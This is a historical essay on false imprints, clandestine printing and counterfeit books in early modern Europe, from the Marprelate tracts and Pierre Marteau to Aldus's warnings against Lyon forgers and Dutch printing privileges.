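The London printer John Wolfe had spent time in Florence, and in the 1580s he printed Italian books in London under foreign imprints. Bibliographers have traced five editions of Machiavelli and three of the satirist Pietro Aretino to his press. Printers in Italy could not openly supply either author's works, because the Catholic Church had put them on its Index of forbidden books in 1559. In 1584 Wolfe printed Machiavelli's *Prince* and *Discourses* with a Palermo imprint, and a volume of Aretino's bawdy dialogues with the imprint "Bengodi",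 a land of plenty in one of Boccaccio's stories. A buyer might have believed the Palermo imprint, though Sicily had its own Inquisition and a careful reader would have doubted that a printer there would take the risk. Readers who knew Boccaccio would have recognized Bengodi as fictional.

The philosopher Giordano Bruno gave a commercial motive for the false imprints on his books when inquisitors in Venice questioned him in 1592. John Charlewood had printed his Italian dialogues in London a few years earlier. Bruno said that the books marked "Venice" came from England, and that the printer had chosen the address because it would help them sell. As a prisoner, he had good reason to blame someone else, and a commercial motive sounded more innocent than a wish to hide. Still, his explanation is plausible, since an Italian book from Venice would have looked more authentic than one from London.

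Wolfe did get into serious trouble with the authorities, but over other people's monopolies. He attacked the system of privileges, went to prison twice and lost printing materials to official seizures. He later changed sides, and by 1588 he was beadle of the Stationers' Company, the officer who helped to hunt down illegal presses. One of his victims was Robert Waldegrave, who printed for the Puritans, Protestants who thought that the Church of England still needed reform. In the first pamphlet that Waldegrave printed for "Martin Marprelate" that autumn, the author took revenge by calling him "John Wolfe, alias Machiavel". "Machiavel" was a common insult for any schemer, but the author probably also knew that Wolfe had printed the Palermo editions.

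### The hunt for Martin Marprelate

The Marprelate tracts were seven illegal pamphlets published between October 1588 and the autumn of 1589. They ridiculed English bishops by name, and very funnily, under a pseudonym formed from "mar" and "prelate". Their imprints were jokes too. The second tract was supposedly from "the other hand of some of the Priests", and a later one from somewhere in Europe not far from "some of the Bouncing Priestes". These addresses could not have misled any officer. The organisers instead protected themselves by moving the press and keeping their helpers ignorant.

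Much of the evidence survives in transcripts that Arber published in 1879 in *An Introductory Sketch to the Martin Marprelate Controversy*. They include witness statements, the archbishop's letters and the brief the Crown lawyer John Puckering prepared against the suspects. The table follows the route the witnesses described.

| When | Where | What the printers produced |
|---|---|---|
| Summer and autumn 1588 | Elizabeth Crane's house, East Molesey, near London | The first tract, the *Epistle* |
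| From November 1588 | Sir Richard Knightley's house at Fawsley, Northamptonshire | The *Epitome* |
| January 1589 | Knightley's farmhouse at Norton | Nothing, for about a fortnight |
| January to Easter 1589 | John Hales's house, Coventry | *Mineral Conclusions*, *Hay Any Work for Cooper*, and a petition to Parliament |
| July 1589 | Roger Wigston's house, Wolston, Warwickshire | *Martin Junior* and *Martin Senior* |
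| August 1589 | Newton Lane, near Manchester | *More Work for the Cooper*, unfinished |

Waldegrave had saved a box of type from the raid on his shop by hiding it under his cloak. John Penry, a Welsh preacher who managed the enterprise, paid a farmer fifty shillings to cart the press to Northamptonshire. It reached Fawsley Hall on a November night with two barrels of ink, a case of type and twelve reams of paper, according to History Today's *The Hunt for Martin Marprelate*. The man who brought the load showed the housekeeper his master's ring to prove that it should be let in. There, Waldegrave used a false name and pretended to be sorting Knightley's title deeds. His successor, John Hodgkins, posed as an embroiderer at Wolston so that the servants would not ask what he was doing in the parlour.

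Even the printers were not supposed to know too much. Hodgkins testified that as he and Penry walked away from the house of Job Throckmorton, a Warwickshire gentleman, he found the manuscript of *Martin Junior* rolled up in the path. He thought somebody had put it there for him to find, which would let him truthfully say that nobody had handed it to him.

The tracts sold well. Nicholas Tomkins, a servant of Elizabeth Crane, said that a copy of the *Epistle* had cost ninepence, that he could have bought any number at sixpence, and that he could have made twenty marks (3,200 pence) by taking them all. If he meant to buy at sixpence and sell at ninepence, that profit implies roughly a thousand copies. This fits the evidence of Henry Sharpe, a Northampton bookbinder, who handled a thousand copies of the petition, about 700 of *Hay Any Work* and 700 or 800 of *Martin Junior*. Humphrey Newman,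 a London cobbler, carried most of them to the city, wearing Knightley's livery to avoid suspicion.

Lord Burghley, the queen's chief minister, told the Archbishop of Canterbury on 14 November 1588 to search for the author, the printers and the distributors. A royal proclamation the next February ordered people to hand in their copies and promised not to punish anyone who had concealed information but came forward within a month. The search still took until August 1589, when the Earl of Derby's men caught Hodgkins and two assistants near Manchester. They had printed about six quires, or bundles of sheets, on one side only.

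Investigators used the type as a lead, as bibliographers later did. Archbishop Whitgift wrote to Burghley that the captured type had been used to print *Martin Junior* and *Martin Senior*. Other printers recognised it as Waldegrave's. Sharpe claimed that he had warned Penry this type would give them away, and had received "a careless answer". Officials also compared the handwriting of the captured manuscript with Penry's, and noticed that in one or two places its author slipped from "Penry" to "I".

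The investigators got most of their story from Sharpe, who gave a long statement on 15 October 1589. He had been in hiding and his wife had already petitioned the Lord Chancellor for mercy, so he had good reason to be helpful and to play down his own part. Much of his account is second-hand, and he often adds "as he thinketh". Other witnesses gave far less. Elizabeth Crane refused to answer under oath because she would not "be her own Hangman". John Udall, a minister who had visited her house while the press was there, kept asking to be excused from answering. Tomkins first said that Waldegrave's type had stayed in Crane's London house for one month, and later said three.

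The authorities had a press, its printers, a binder and the names of five houses, but they still may have identified the wrong writer. They decided that Penry was Martin, which Penry always denied. The leading candidate today is Throckmorton, who escaped punishment. The invented name protected the author better than constant moving protected the press, because a captured printer could reveal where he had worked but might never have known whose words he was setting.

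Punishment depended heavily on rank. The Star Chamber fined Knightley £2,000, yet he was back in Parliament within a decade. Udall received a death sentence for a different book and died in prison around the end of 1592. The Crown hanged Penry in May 1593 for other seditious writings. Waldegrave left for La Rochelle and later became a printer to the King of Scotland. In 1579, about ten years before the tracts, John Stubbes and his publisher William Page had their right hands cut off for a pamphlet against the queen's proposed French marriage (Clayton 2022, *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637*). The printer, Hugh Singleton, was spared because of his age.

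Such threats also affected bookbinders, whom the authorities did not always treat severely. Day (2018), in *Deceit, Self-Interest, and Censorship*, found that fear of reprisal sometimes led English binders to obstruct forbidden books. Sharpe was less timid and stitched hundreds of copies of the petition and of *Hay Any Work*. But he twice declined to work at the press itself, the second time after his wife came back from London with news of how angry the court was.

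### Pierre Marteau of Cologne

Unlike Martin Marprelate's imprints, which belonged to one group of conspirators, the name Pierre Marteau belonged to nobody, so anyone could use it. Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Pierre Marteau (Peter Hammer)*, a page from the German national library, dates its first use to 1660 and credits the Elzevier firm of Amsterdam. Fine Books & Collections (2010), a collectors' magazine, names Jean Elzevier of Leiden. Both accounts point to the Elzevier family, which had businesses in both cities, but neither comes from the printer.

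French publishers took up the name, and German ones translated it as Peter Hammer. Over about two hundred years, several hundred books appeared under one name or the other. Almost forty German firms used it, including respectable houses such as Brockhaus and Cotta. The books were mostly political, anticlerical or erotic, and some were piracies. Ball describes a 1694 French translation of Petronius's *Satyricon* that includes the passages an English translator still left out in 1913.

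Marteau's full name was ordinary enough, and Cologne was a plausible address for him. It lay outside the reach of the French police but close enough to France for a French-speaking printer to have settled there and sent books across the border. Americana Exchange, a magazine for book dealers, suggests that printers used such addresses to send the police looking in remote countries full of heretics. But Cologne was a Catholic city, which does not fit that explanation and made it an odd home for a man who specialised in attacks on the clergy. Educated readers may have found the choice funny.

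Many of the books really came from the Dutch Republic. The Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands entry *Marteau, Pierre* marks him as fictitious but lists activity in Amsterdam at various dates from 1670 to 1761, with shops at the sign of Agrippa in 1740 and near the exchange in 1745. The CERL Thesaurus entry for his fictitious widow, *Marteau, Pierre, wed*, adds The Hague, Rotterdam, Liège and other towns. According to this entry, several publishers used the name, usually with Cologne as a false address.

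Readers had plenty of hints that Marteau did not exist. Later imprints named his widow, his son and colleagues called "The Nail" and "The Anvil". In 1794 the Leipzig publisher Georg Voss jokingly pretended to be shocked that anyone had not heard of the famous, century-old firm of Peter Hammer, as Marteau was called in German, whose books still turned up at almost every fair. Around 1810 someone etched Hammer's portrait. This evidence is better for the eighteenth century than for the first years of the name, and Voss, as a publisher, would have known more than his customers. An ordinary buyer in 1665 might well have taken Marteau for a real man.

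The name "Marteau" remained useful even after it was publicly known to be invented, because buyers and police needed different things from an imprint. A buyer wanted to know what sort of book it was, and could tell fairly well from "Marteau", which had become associated with forbidden subjects. A prosecutor had to find a particular person and prove what he had done, and knowing that Marteau was invented did not tell him which of dozens of printers had used the name.

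Omitting the imprint would also have denied the prosecutor a defendant, but the invented name had two further uses. It advertised the contents, and it let a bookseller caught with copies claim that he had bought a foreign book from a foreign dealer. Customs officers could recognize the name as easily as customers could, so it would have been most useful where officers opened few crates or had orders to let such books through.

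Governments sometimes offered rewards to uncover secret authors and publishers. Ball found a printed note inside a Marteau book of 1689, *La Source des malheurs d'Angleterre*, about a reward of 5,000 louis d'or for the discovery of its author and publisher. A bookseller printed the note, which is undated. It may record a real offer, but mentioning a huge reward would also have helped a bookseller sell an old copy.

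Printing inside France was dangerous whatever address the title page gave. In November 1694 the Paris authorities hanged a journeyman printer and a binder's assistant over libels about Louis XIV's secret marriage to Madame de Maintenon. Historians are unsure which books these were. A Parisian named Bruneau recorded the titles in his journal, and one editor identified one of them with a surviving 36-page pamphlet bearing the imprint "Cologne, Jean Le Blanc". Rare Book Monthly reports that other scholars think Bruneau meant a different book, now lost. Both hanged men were workmen, and the publishers, whose identities the title page concealed, were harder to reach.

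### French officials who approved false addresses

In eighteenth-century France the government became a party to false imprints. A book with full official approval carried a privilege and the printed statement of the censor who had read it, which made the Crown and the censor answerable for its contents. Claude-Adrien Helvétius's *De l'esprit* (1758), a materialist account of the mind, appeared with both. It outraged the Church and the high courts, the Crown withdrew the privilege, and the censor lost his post at the foreign ministry.

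French officials gave tacit permission to books that were too bold to endorse but not bad enough to ban. A censor read the manuscript in the usual way, and an official entered the title in a register. The book then appeared without printed approval, often with an address such as London or Amsterdam. The register was officially for books printed abroad that could be sold in France, but many of them were printed in Paris. For still riskier books, the police might give only a spoken assurance that they would not interfere.

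Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who directed the book trade from 1750 to 1763, relied heavily on these permissions. He later explained that officials sometimes did not dare to authorise a book publicly yet felt they could not forbid it. The false address let them permit the book without publicly authorising it, and it kept business in France that would otherwise have gone to Dutch and Swiss printers.

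The printer, the censor, the director of the book trade and the police therefore all knew that the address was false, and regular buyers probably guessed. Although it deceived hardly anybody, the false address was still useful, mainly against the Church, the courts and foreign ambassadors, who could not accuse the king of approving a book that had officially come from London.

A tacit permission gave the printer much less security than a privilege. The *Encyclopédie*, edited by Denis Diderot, lost its privilege in 1759 after seven volumes. Its printer, André-François Le Breton, carried on in Paris with the government's knowledge and issued the last ten volumes of text together in 1765. Their title pages named Samuel Faulche of Neuchâtel, a real Swiss bookseller who had not printed them. The next year Le Breton disobeyed an order by delivering sets to subscribers at Versailles, and he spent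 about a week in the Bastille. Officials had tolerated the false imprint for years, but he had no document to protect him if they changed their minds.

The police meanwhile collected information on people rather than title pages. Joseph d'Hémery, the inspector responsible for the book trade, compiled files on about 500 writers between 1748 and 1753, noting their ages, appearance, addresses and friends. He had informers in printing shops and cafés. In Paris and the provinces, officers of the booksellers' guilds helped the government open and inspect crates of books. Inspectors could then judge a book by its contents, so a respectable imprint did little to protect it.

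### The letters from Neuchâtel

The best inside record of the trade, which police files describe from its enemies' point of view, comes from the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a Swiss printing and bookselling business that operated from 1769 to 1794. Neuchâtel was a principality under the King of Prussia, so French officials could not raid the firm. About 25,000 of its letters survive, along with its account books. It published more than 220 works, most of them piracies, and also sold many other publishers' books. Faulche, whose name appears on the *Encyclopédie*, was one of its founders.

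The historian Robert Darnton, who spent decades with this archive, found that booksellers called forbidden works "philosophical books", a trade term that covered atheism, political scandal and pornography. Dealers listed these works separately from their ordinary catalogues. Smugglers sold a kind of insurance. For a percentage of a crate's value, they undertook to get it over the French border, and they paid compensation if customs seized it. Packers also hid forbidden sheets among the leaves of harmless books, which was easy because publishers normally shipped books unbound.

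The letters show that this firm's false addresses cannot have been meant to deceive the booksellers who ordered from it. A bookseller in France who ordered a book marked "London" had written to Neuchâtel for it, received the bill from there, and arranged with the firm how to get the book past customs. People in the trade knew where a book came from through their correspondence and credit, and could largely ignore the title page.

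The Baron d'Holbach's bestselling atheist treatise *Système de la nature* (1770) gave London as its place of publication, but Marc-Michel Rey had printed it in Amsterdam. It was also falsely attributed to Jean-Baptiste de Mirabaud, a former secretary of the French Academy who had died in 1760 and could no longer be punished. The high court in Paris condemned the book to be burned. The Société typographique de Neuchâtel reprinted it anyway. People in the town evidently knew who had printed it, and two of the firm's directors lost their public positions in the scandal that followed.

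A change in customs procedure hurt the firm more than prosecutions had. In June 1783 the French foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, ordered all imported books sent to Paris for inspection before they went on to their destination. A crate for Lyon now had to make a long, expensive detour and pass inspectors who resented foreign competition. The letters Darnton studied show the firm's trade with France shrinking badly afterwards. No imprint could get a book around the order, which applied to every import, whatever was printed on its title page.

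Darnton used the orders to identify which forbidden books French readers wanted, and he listed 720 such titles in circulation between 1769 and 1789. Simon Burrows and Mark Curran later put the firm's accounts into a database, which tracks about 400,000 copies of some 4,000 titles across Europe. They doubt that the firm represents the whole French trade. It sold most readily what it had printed itself or obtained by exchange, it had customers from Ireland to Russia, and its French business changed greatly after 1783. Darnton had preferred orders to sales partly because an order records what a bookseller wanted even when the firm could not supply it. But he used a sample of booksellers, and a different sample might have produced a different list.

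The argument matters less for false imprints than for the history of French reading. Both sides accept that the firm dealt in books with false addresses and that its customers ordered them knowingly. Neither method measures how many such books there were, because the letters and accounts identify books by title and seldom mention the imprint. Burrows has since used other records to correct the balance, including those from the stamping of pirated copies after 1777.

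### How severe was censorship?

Court records and police files make censorship look harsh because they record the cases in which somebody was caught. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie tried to correct this by comparing the number of cases with the total number of books. He estimated that the London trade produced about 100,000 titles and editions between 1641 and 1700. In the parliamentary journals, state papers and guild court books, he found only 400 that officials had regarded as suspect, or 0.4%. Very few of the 400 led to a charge, and he concluded that fear of the courts had practically no effect on the trade.

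Robertson (2009), in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, searched many more sources, including trial reports, county records and the papers of the government's press officers. He counted at least 2,500 suspect titles and editions against about 90,607 surviving publications, or 2.75%, almost seven times McKenzie's figure. He also objected that McKenzie had allowed for lost books but not for lost records.

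That objection explains only a little of the gap. If a quarter of the records had also disappeared, McKenzie's 400 cases would rise to about 533, or 0.5%. Robertson applied the same allowance to both his totals, which leaves his percentage unchanged. His printed calculation uses 2,300 suspect titles instead of 2,500, but his 2.75% matches the higher number. Most of the gap comes from Robertson's wider search and the way he counted editions. The *Eikon Basilike*, a book of meditations published as the work of the executed Charles I, appears once in the journals of the House of Commons. It went through 38 English editions in 1649 alone, and Robertson thinks the government's order covered all of them.

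He takes the drop to only four British editions between 1650 and 1660 as proof that suppression could work. Suppression probably explains part of the drop, but 38 editions in one year may have already supplied most of the people who wanted the book. Some later printings could also have carried the date 1649, which would make the drop look steeper than it was.

Robertson also quotes counts of official action against books after publication, which rose sharply under the first two Stuart kings.

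| Ruler | Years covered | Recorded actions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth I | 45 | 23 | 0.5 |
| James I | 22 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Charles I, to 1640 | 15 | 70 | 4.7 |

The increase is too large to dismiss, but officials did not necessarily become nine times as strict. More books were appearing, more of them criticised the government, and officials may have kept better records. Clayton's evidence suggests that officials and the illicit trade they were prosecuting both became better organised. He traces a network of illicit printers and publishers on both sides of the North Sea, with links to political groups, that kept working from about 1604 to 1637 despite rising prosecutions.

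Even by Robertson's higher figure, officials took a recorded interest in only about one title in 36, whereas about one British book in four before 1800 had no printer's name. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most books without a printer's name never drew the authorities' attention. Some printers had no reason to sign their work, while others had something to hide and concealed it well enough that no file exists.

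Censorship before publication left even fewer traces. Charles I blocked Sir Robert Filmer's *Patriarcha*, a defence of royal power, and Charles II blocked Thomas Hobbes's *Behemoth*, a history of the civil war. For decades neither book appeared in the official records as a suppressed work. Licensers also changed manuscripts before approving them. Nobody can count the pamphlets that authors decided not to write after hearing what happened to Stubbes.

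The guild's register is also an unreliable list of legal books. Many booksellers who had a licence skipped entry to save the fourpence fee. Books from Oxford, Cambridge, York, Edinburgh and Dublin did not have to be entered, nor did those printed under a royal patent. In the early 1690s somebody tore several leaves out of the register, apparently to make it easier to pirate another bookseller's titles.

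## Warnings, marks and privileges against counterfeits

Police files and trial records mostly concern printers who wanted to hide. Publishers and authors whose work was copied left petitions, public warnings and angry prefaces, in which they explained how to recognise a genuine copy. They wanted sympathy and compensation, so they may have exaggerated the harm. Their accounts of the marks they used and how copyists responded are more reliable, and some of the copies survive to check them against.

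### Aldus Manutius and the printers of Lyon

In 1501 the Venetian printer and scholar Aldus Manutius began to publish Latin classics as small octavos in italic, a slanting type that no press had used before. Buyers could carry the books with them, and Aldus suggested to one army captain that he take them to the battlefield. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Aldus Manutius's Warning against the Printers of Lyon (1503)*, puts Aldus's print runs at 1,500 to 3,000 copies, when most editions had 300 or 400.

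Printers in Brescia and Lyon were soon copying Aldus's books. In October 1502 Aldus told the Venetian Senate that they were also giving false places of printing in the colophon, the statement of origin at the end of a book. A printer in Brescia would name Florence, and a printer in Lyon would name Venice. Publishers usually asked for a privilege on a particular title, but Aldus asked for the sole right to use his Greek and italic types for any text. The Senate granted it, and anyone who infringed it would lose the books and pay 200 ducats for each offence. Pope Alexander VI granted a similar privilege, and Aldus later printed the threat of excommunication on a title page.

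The Senate had no power in Lyon, and the printers there ignored the Pope. But their copies generally did not openly claim to be Aldus's. They lacked the date, name, and device of a dolphin wound round an anchor that his own volumes had, according to *Les contrefaçons lyonnaises des éditions aldines*, a French study of the copies. A customer who knew Aldus's books by their type and size could still mistake a copy for one of his.

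On 16 March 1503 Aldus published a warning on a single large sheet, for people to post in public and send abroad. He complained that the paper of the Lyon forgeries smelled strange and that their letters had a certain "Frenchiness". He then listed each forgery's misprints and missing passages so that customers could tell it from the genuine edition.

The Lyon printers used Aldus's list to correct their work. *Flattery and Forgery*, an online exhibition by the Grolier Club, a New York society of book collectors, includes some of the results. Aldus had written that the genuine edition of the Roman poet Lucan opened with a letter of dedication and the counterfeit did not. The exhibition has a Lyon counterfeit that includes the letter, so its printer had very probably read the warning. A Lyon Virgil contains only some of the errors that Aldus listed. The exhibition's curators think the printer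 left these in so that he could deny counterfeiting if accused, although he may simply have been careless.

A printer could fix a misprint by changing a few letters, but other faults were harder to correct. The first Lyon edition of Juvenal had two blanks where Greek words belonged because the printer had no Greek type, and he would have had to buy or borrow some to fill them. Better paper also cost money. Aldus would have helped his rivals less if he had listed only the faults that were expensive to repair, but those were of little use to a buyer who had never handled a genuine copy.

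Only one copy of the sheet survives, so we don't know how many customers the warning reached. Kostylo thinks it may have protected Aldus's reputation among scholars, who cared about accurate texts. Copying continued in Lyon and Florence. By 1514 a Lyon publisher, Barthélemy Trot, was putting his own name and city on a book in Aldus's style, and he sold an octavo of the poet Silius Italicus nine years before the Aldine press printed that author. Customers evidently wanted this kind of book from other publishers too.

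Aldus had some success in court. In 1507 he sued the Florentine printer Filippo Giunti, who had been reprinting his editions openly and had credited him in one preface with correcting the text. The trial records have not survived, but ten years later the Giunti family asked the Venetian authorities to lift a sentence of banishment imposed for infringing Aldus's privileges. Giunti also seems to have avoided Aldus's titles after the case. He was easier to sue than the anonymous printers of Lyon because he signed his books and his family did business in Venice.

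### The dolphin that faced the wrong way

After Aldus died in 1515, copyists in Florence began to imitate his dolphin-and-anchor device as well as his type. A preface in the Aldine press's 1518 edition of the Roman historian Livy contains a complaint that some Florentine printers had put the device on a grammar by Aldus. According to the preface, anyone who knew the firm's books could detect the fraud because the dolphin's head pointed left instead of right. Kostylo credits the complaint to Aldus, who had died three years earlier. The Grolier Club's catalogue entry for the edition, *Decades with the Epitome of Florus*, names his partner Andrea Torresani as the printer of those volumes.

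The mistake probably came from the way people copied pictures. A woodblock prints in reverse, so a craftsman who copies a printed device straight onto a new block gets a mirror image. He can avoid this by drawing the design backwards first, which is more work but takes no rare skill. A reversed device is therefore good evidence of a copy, but one that faces the right way is only weak evidence that the book is genuine.

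The Grolier Club has shown a Florentine counterfeit of Ovid, printed in about 1519, on which a crude little dolphin winds the wrong way round the anchor. If the date is right, the printers either had not seen the complaint in the Livy or did not think it worth cutting a new block. Somebody has written A, M and R on the device in ink, for Aldus Manutius Romanus. A seller may have added the letters to make the book more convincing, or an owner may have added them believing it was genuine. If an owner did, the fraud was less obvious than the Aldine press supposed.

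Kostylo knows of no Venetian printer who took anyone to court over a forged printer's mark. In France, a royal edict of 1539 warned customers about inferior books with false printers' marks. The city council of Nuremberg, the German city where the artist Albrecht Dürer lived, did act against a forged mark. Dürer put his initials, a D inside an A, on his woodcuts and engravings, and a foreign dealer was selling copies with the same initials. The council ordered the dealer to remove the initials or lose the goods.

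The council protected Dürer's monogram but still allowed others to copy his pictures. Karol (2023), a legal scholar's article that begins with Dürer's case, reports that copyists kept reproducing his work but replaced his monogram with their own marks. Dürer still lost sales to them, but his customers could trust the monogram more than before.

### Luther's lamb and rose

*Following the Trail of Counterfeits in the Folger's Reformation Collection*, an article on the Folger library's blog, The Collation, estimates that about one in five books published in the Holy Roman Empire in the 1520s was by Martin Luther. Luther published in Wittenberg, and dozens of printers elsewhere put a false Wittenberg imprint on their reprints. Some lived in cities that had banned his works. Many others kept using the false imprint after their cities had accepted his teaching, probably because they thought Wittenberg's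 name helped sell books.

Some of these printers made little effort to hide. The title page of one reprint of a Luther tract on marriage gives Wittenberg and the year 1530, but the colophon at the back names Nuremberg, as Pitts Theology Library's *How to Identify Counterfeits?* points out. A printer afraid of the authorities would have changed both, but this one falsified only the title page, which customers saw first.

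Heinrich Steiner of Augsburg copied a decorative border from the workshop of Lucas Cranach, the Wittenberg painter who was Luther's friend and publisher, and his title page looked almost identical to the original. When the Folger's cataloguers later corrected the place of printing to Augsburg, they still credited the border to Cranach's workshop.

Luther and Cranach introduced a seal for authorised editions in 1524, according to History News Network's *What's in a Coat-of-Arms?*, after booksellers obtained the manuscript of Luther's revised Latin Bible and published it before Cranach's press could. The seal showed the Lamb of God holding a flag with a cross, with blood running from its wound into a chalice. The colophon of The Library of Trinity College Dublin's copy of Luther's German Old Testament, *Das Allte Testament deutsch*, has the lamb and a rose side by side with the initials M.L.

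The dates do not quite agree. The Dublin library catalogues its copy under 1523, a year before the seal supposedly existed. Luther published his Bible translation in parts, so 1523 may be the date of an earlier part than the one with the colophon. History News Network dates the rose to about 1530, when the Elector of Saxony's family gave Luther a signet ring. That gift made the rose his formal seal, but people had associated a rose with him since 1520.

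Dürer's initials and the Aldine dolphin identified who had made an object, while Luther's seal guaranteed the text. Readers who cared about salvation had reason to want his exact words, and some reprinters were adding other people's translations to his Bible. But the seal was a woodcut, and Steiner had already shown how well a rival could copy one. History News Network considers the seal weak protection. It also had no legal force, so a printer could leave it off a reprint without breaking any rule.

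Luther did not rely on it for long. After a typesetter stole part of another of his manuscripts and had it printed in Nuremberg, Luther complained to the city council without result. In 1525 he published a preface comparing such printers to highwaymen. The title page of his complete Bible of 1534 announced a privilege from the Elector of Saxony, as the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The Luther Bible (1534)* shows. The privilege could not bind printers outside Saxony.

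In 1541 Luther added a "Warning to the Printers" to his Bible. Kawohl (2008), in *Commentary on Luther's Warning to the Printers (1541)*, finds three arguments in it: Luther quoted St Paul on greed as the root of evil, called reprinting a form of robbery, and complained that reprinters were inaccurate. Kawohl also thinks that the reprints did much to spread Luther's fame and the Reformation, so Luther benefited from the number of copies even though he objected to their errors.

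### How much a privilege was worth

A privilege gave a mark legal force, but a buyer could not easily find out whether a book really had a privilege. Kostylo found that Venice neither publicised its privileges nor kept a systematic record of them, so even the officials who granted them could lose track. In 1496 they gave Aldus a twenty-year monopoly on his Greek type. Two years later they gave Gabriele da Brasichella a privilege for a "new invention" that closely imitated Aldus's type, and they reaffirmed it when Gabriele complained of threats to his business.

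Printers also claimed privileges they did not have. In Strasbourg the physician Walther Ryff and the printer Balthasar Beck invented an imperial privilege for several books, and the city council summoned them in 1540. In 1552 a Venetian court fined two men 15 and 10 ducats for falsely claiming a privilege for a treatise on astrology. In both cases officials caught a false claim that an ordinary customer could not have checked.

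The Dutch Republic printed more books per head than any other country in the seventeenth century but granted few privileges. The States-General, the assembly of all the provinces, issued 534 between 1572 and 1700, and the States of Holland, the assembly of the richest province, issued 572. Hylkema compares these figures, which come from the historian Simon Groenveld, with a total of more than 100,000 books. The rate was even lower in the eighteenth century, at about 1,000 privileged publications out of some 200,000.

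These figures slightly understate the reach of privileges, since a single grant could cover many titles. From 1684 the Amsterdam theatre, the Schouwburg, had one privilege for every play it had performed or would perform. Even so, most Dutch publishers did without privileges. Applications were expensive, and some publishers disliked the idea. Jan Jansz Deutel, a Mennonite and a pacifist, refused to seek a privilege for the sea captain's journal that Joost Hartgers later reprinted. In his 1646 preface, Deutel asked whether a book always had to go about with a "bodyguard".

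### The counterfeit of *Self-stryt*

The Middelburg bookseller Jan Pietersz van de Venne obtained a four-year privilege, dated 16 May 1620, for Jacob Cats's poem *Self-stryt*. It threatened copyists with confiscation and a fine. A pirate still reproduced the whole book, including the extract from the privilege, but misspelled *verbeurte*, the Dutch word for forfeiture.

Van de Venne brought out a second edition a year later with new pictures and a longer text. He put "four-year privilege" on the title page, though this was the old privilege, with three years left to run. In 1622 he opened Cats's next book, *Tooneel van de Mannelicke Achtbaerheyt* ("Theatre of Manly Honour"), with a warning nearly four pages long, addressed to magistrates and bailiffs as well as readers.

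He named three pictures in *Self-stryt* to compare. The woman with an apple on page 50, who stands for gluttony, is on the left in his edition and on the right in the counterfeit. The women on pages 64 and 111 have changed sides too. The counterfeiter had evidently copied the printed pictures directly onto new plates, so they came out reversed, like the Florentine dolphin.

This was a better test than a list of misprints, because the pirate could not correct the pictures without engraving them again. But the warning came out two years after the counterfeit, in a different book, so a reader who had bought *Self-stryt* in 1620 would learn which side the woman belonged on only by buying or borrowing the new volume.

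Van de Venne also disliked the pirate's dirty paper and ugly pictures, but he was most angry about the forged privilege. He called it an insult to the States-General and asked officials to punish the culprits for the sake of its authority. He never mentioned the money he had lost. Hylkema notes that he ignored the cheaper pirated editions, which had no privilege, and concludes that he valued the privilege as official recognition that his book was the true one.

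Her reading is plausible, but Van de Venne wanted magistrates to spend time on his case, and an insult to the government was more likely to move them than a bookseller's losses. His warning is better evidence of what he thought would persuade officials than of what his customers believed.

Nothing suggests that the magistrates acted. The States-General gave *Tooneel* a seven-year privilege in July 1622, the longest Van de Venne had received. Somebody, quite possibly the same printer, soon counterfeited that book as well. The copy again included the privilege but left out Van de Venne's warning, so that its buyers would not see it. The printers of Lyon had instead used Aldus's warning to correct their copies.

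### The States Bible

The States Bible was the first Dutch translation of the Bible that the state had approved, and the right to print it was the most valuable printing right in the Republic. The States-General granted that right for fifteen years, in every format, to Machteld van Wouw, the widow of its official printer. Other publishers were furious at this monopoly and began to talk of reprinting the Bible despite the threat of prison.

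On 23 December 1639 the States-General publicly warned the inhabitants of the Republic to accept no copy of its translation as "good, original, and authentic" unless the widow and heirs had printed it. The warning did much more than protect her income. The government had paid close attention to the translation and feared that careless reprints would damage it, so it now presented itself as the judge of which copies were genuine.

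Some city governments instead promised to protect anyone who reprinted the Bible. In the 1640s a group of leading Amsterdam printers reprinted it with the city's consent. They imitated the original title page closely, but they put Amsterdam's coat of arms beside the lion of the Republic and replaced the view of Leiden at the foot with a view of Amsterdam. They also named the Amsterdam printer and cited the consent of the mayor and governors where the original mentioned its privilege.

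The Amsterdam edition was much smaller than Van Wouw's heavy folio, a book made of sheets folded only once, and had shorter marginal notes, so nobody who handled both could have confused them. The smaller edition was cheaper, easier to read at home, and a great commercial success. Hylkema sees the close imitation of the title page as a challenge, because it showed that the printers could have made an exact copy if they had wanted to.

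Many buyers apparently did not care whether a Bible met the States-General's definition of authentic. They may have cared about the text and trusted Amsterdam to print it properly, or simply wanted a Bible they could afford. We cannot tell from the sales which motive they had. In either case, the pirates did not need to forge the States-General's approval, because they had the approval of Amsterdam, which was powerful enough to ignore the national government.

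### Why the states denied endorsing books

Apart from the warning of 1639, the Dutch authorities usually insisted that a privilege was not an endorsement. The States-General said so after a scandal in 1669 over a book by Pieter de la Court on how Holland should govern itself. In 1670 Jan Rieuwertsz, the publisher of Spinoza's *Tractatus*, received a privilege for Gerard Brandt's history of the Reformation. In it, the government stated that it was protecting him against reprints, not approving the contents or adding any credit to them. The Schouwburg's privilege contained almost the same statement, and publishers of the theatre's plays had to print the privilege in full.

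The authorities had good reason to keep repeating this. A publisher needed protection for his investment whether or not church ministers liked the book, and the government could hardly grant it if every privilege made it answerable for what the author had written. When Rieuwertsz brought out a second edition of Brandt's history in 1677, the States-General granted a new privilege, then hastily withdrew it because the national synod objected. French officials solved a similar problem with tacit permissions, which left the government's approval off the page, but a Dutch privilege was useful only if publishers displayed it.

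The denials suggest that readers did take privileges as approval, as Hylkema argues. Officials would not have needed to repeat the disclaimer more than twenty years later if the first had corrected this belief. Readers had some grounds for it, since a privilege at least meant that the book had not alarmed the officials who granted it. The States-General refused privileges to seditious or scandalous works, vetted contents more closely after 1670, and in 1762 cancelled the privilege of Rousseau's *Emile* because of its "wicked and pernicious statements".

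Publishers could take advantage of the misunderstanding. In 1691 an Amsterdam firm sold a comedy by Antoine Jacob de Montfleury as the work of his more popular rival Molière, under the Schouwburg's genuine privilege, including its disclaimer. In 1671 Daniel Elsevier of Amsterdam published a French translation of a fabricated chronicle of the Arab conquest of Spain, with a title page that claimed a royal privilege. The privilege was probably a Spanish one from 1653, which had expired after eight years and had never applied in Amsterdam. Elsevier printed no extract from it, so buyers could not see which king had granted it or when.

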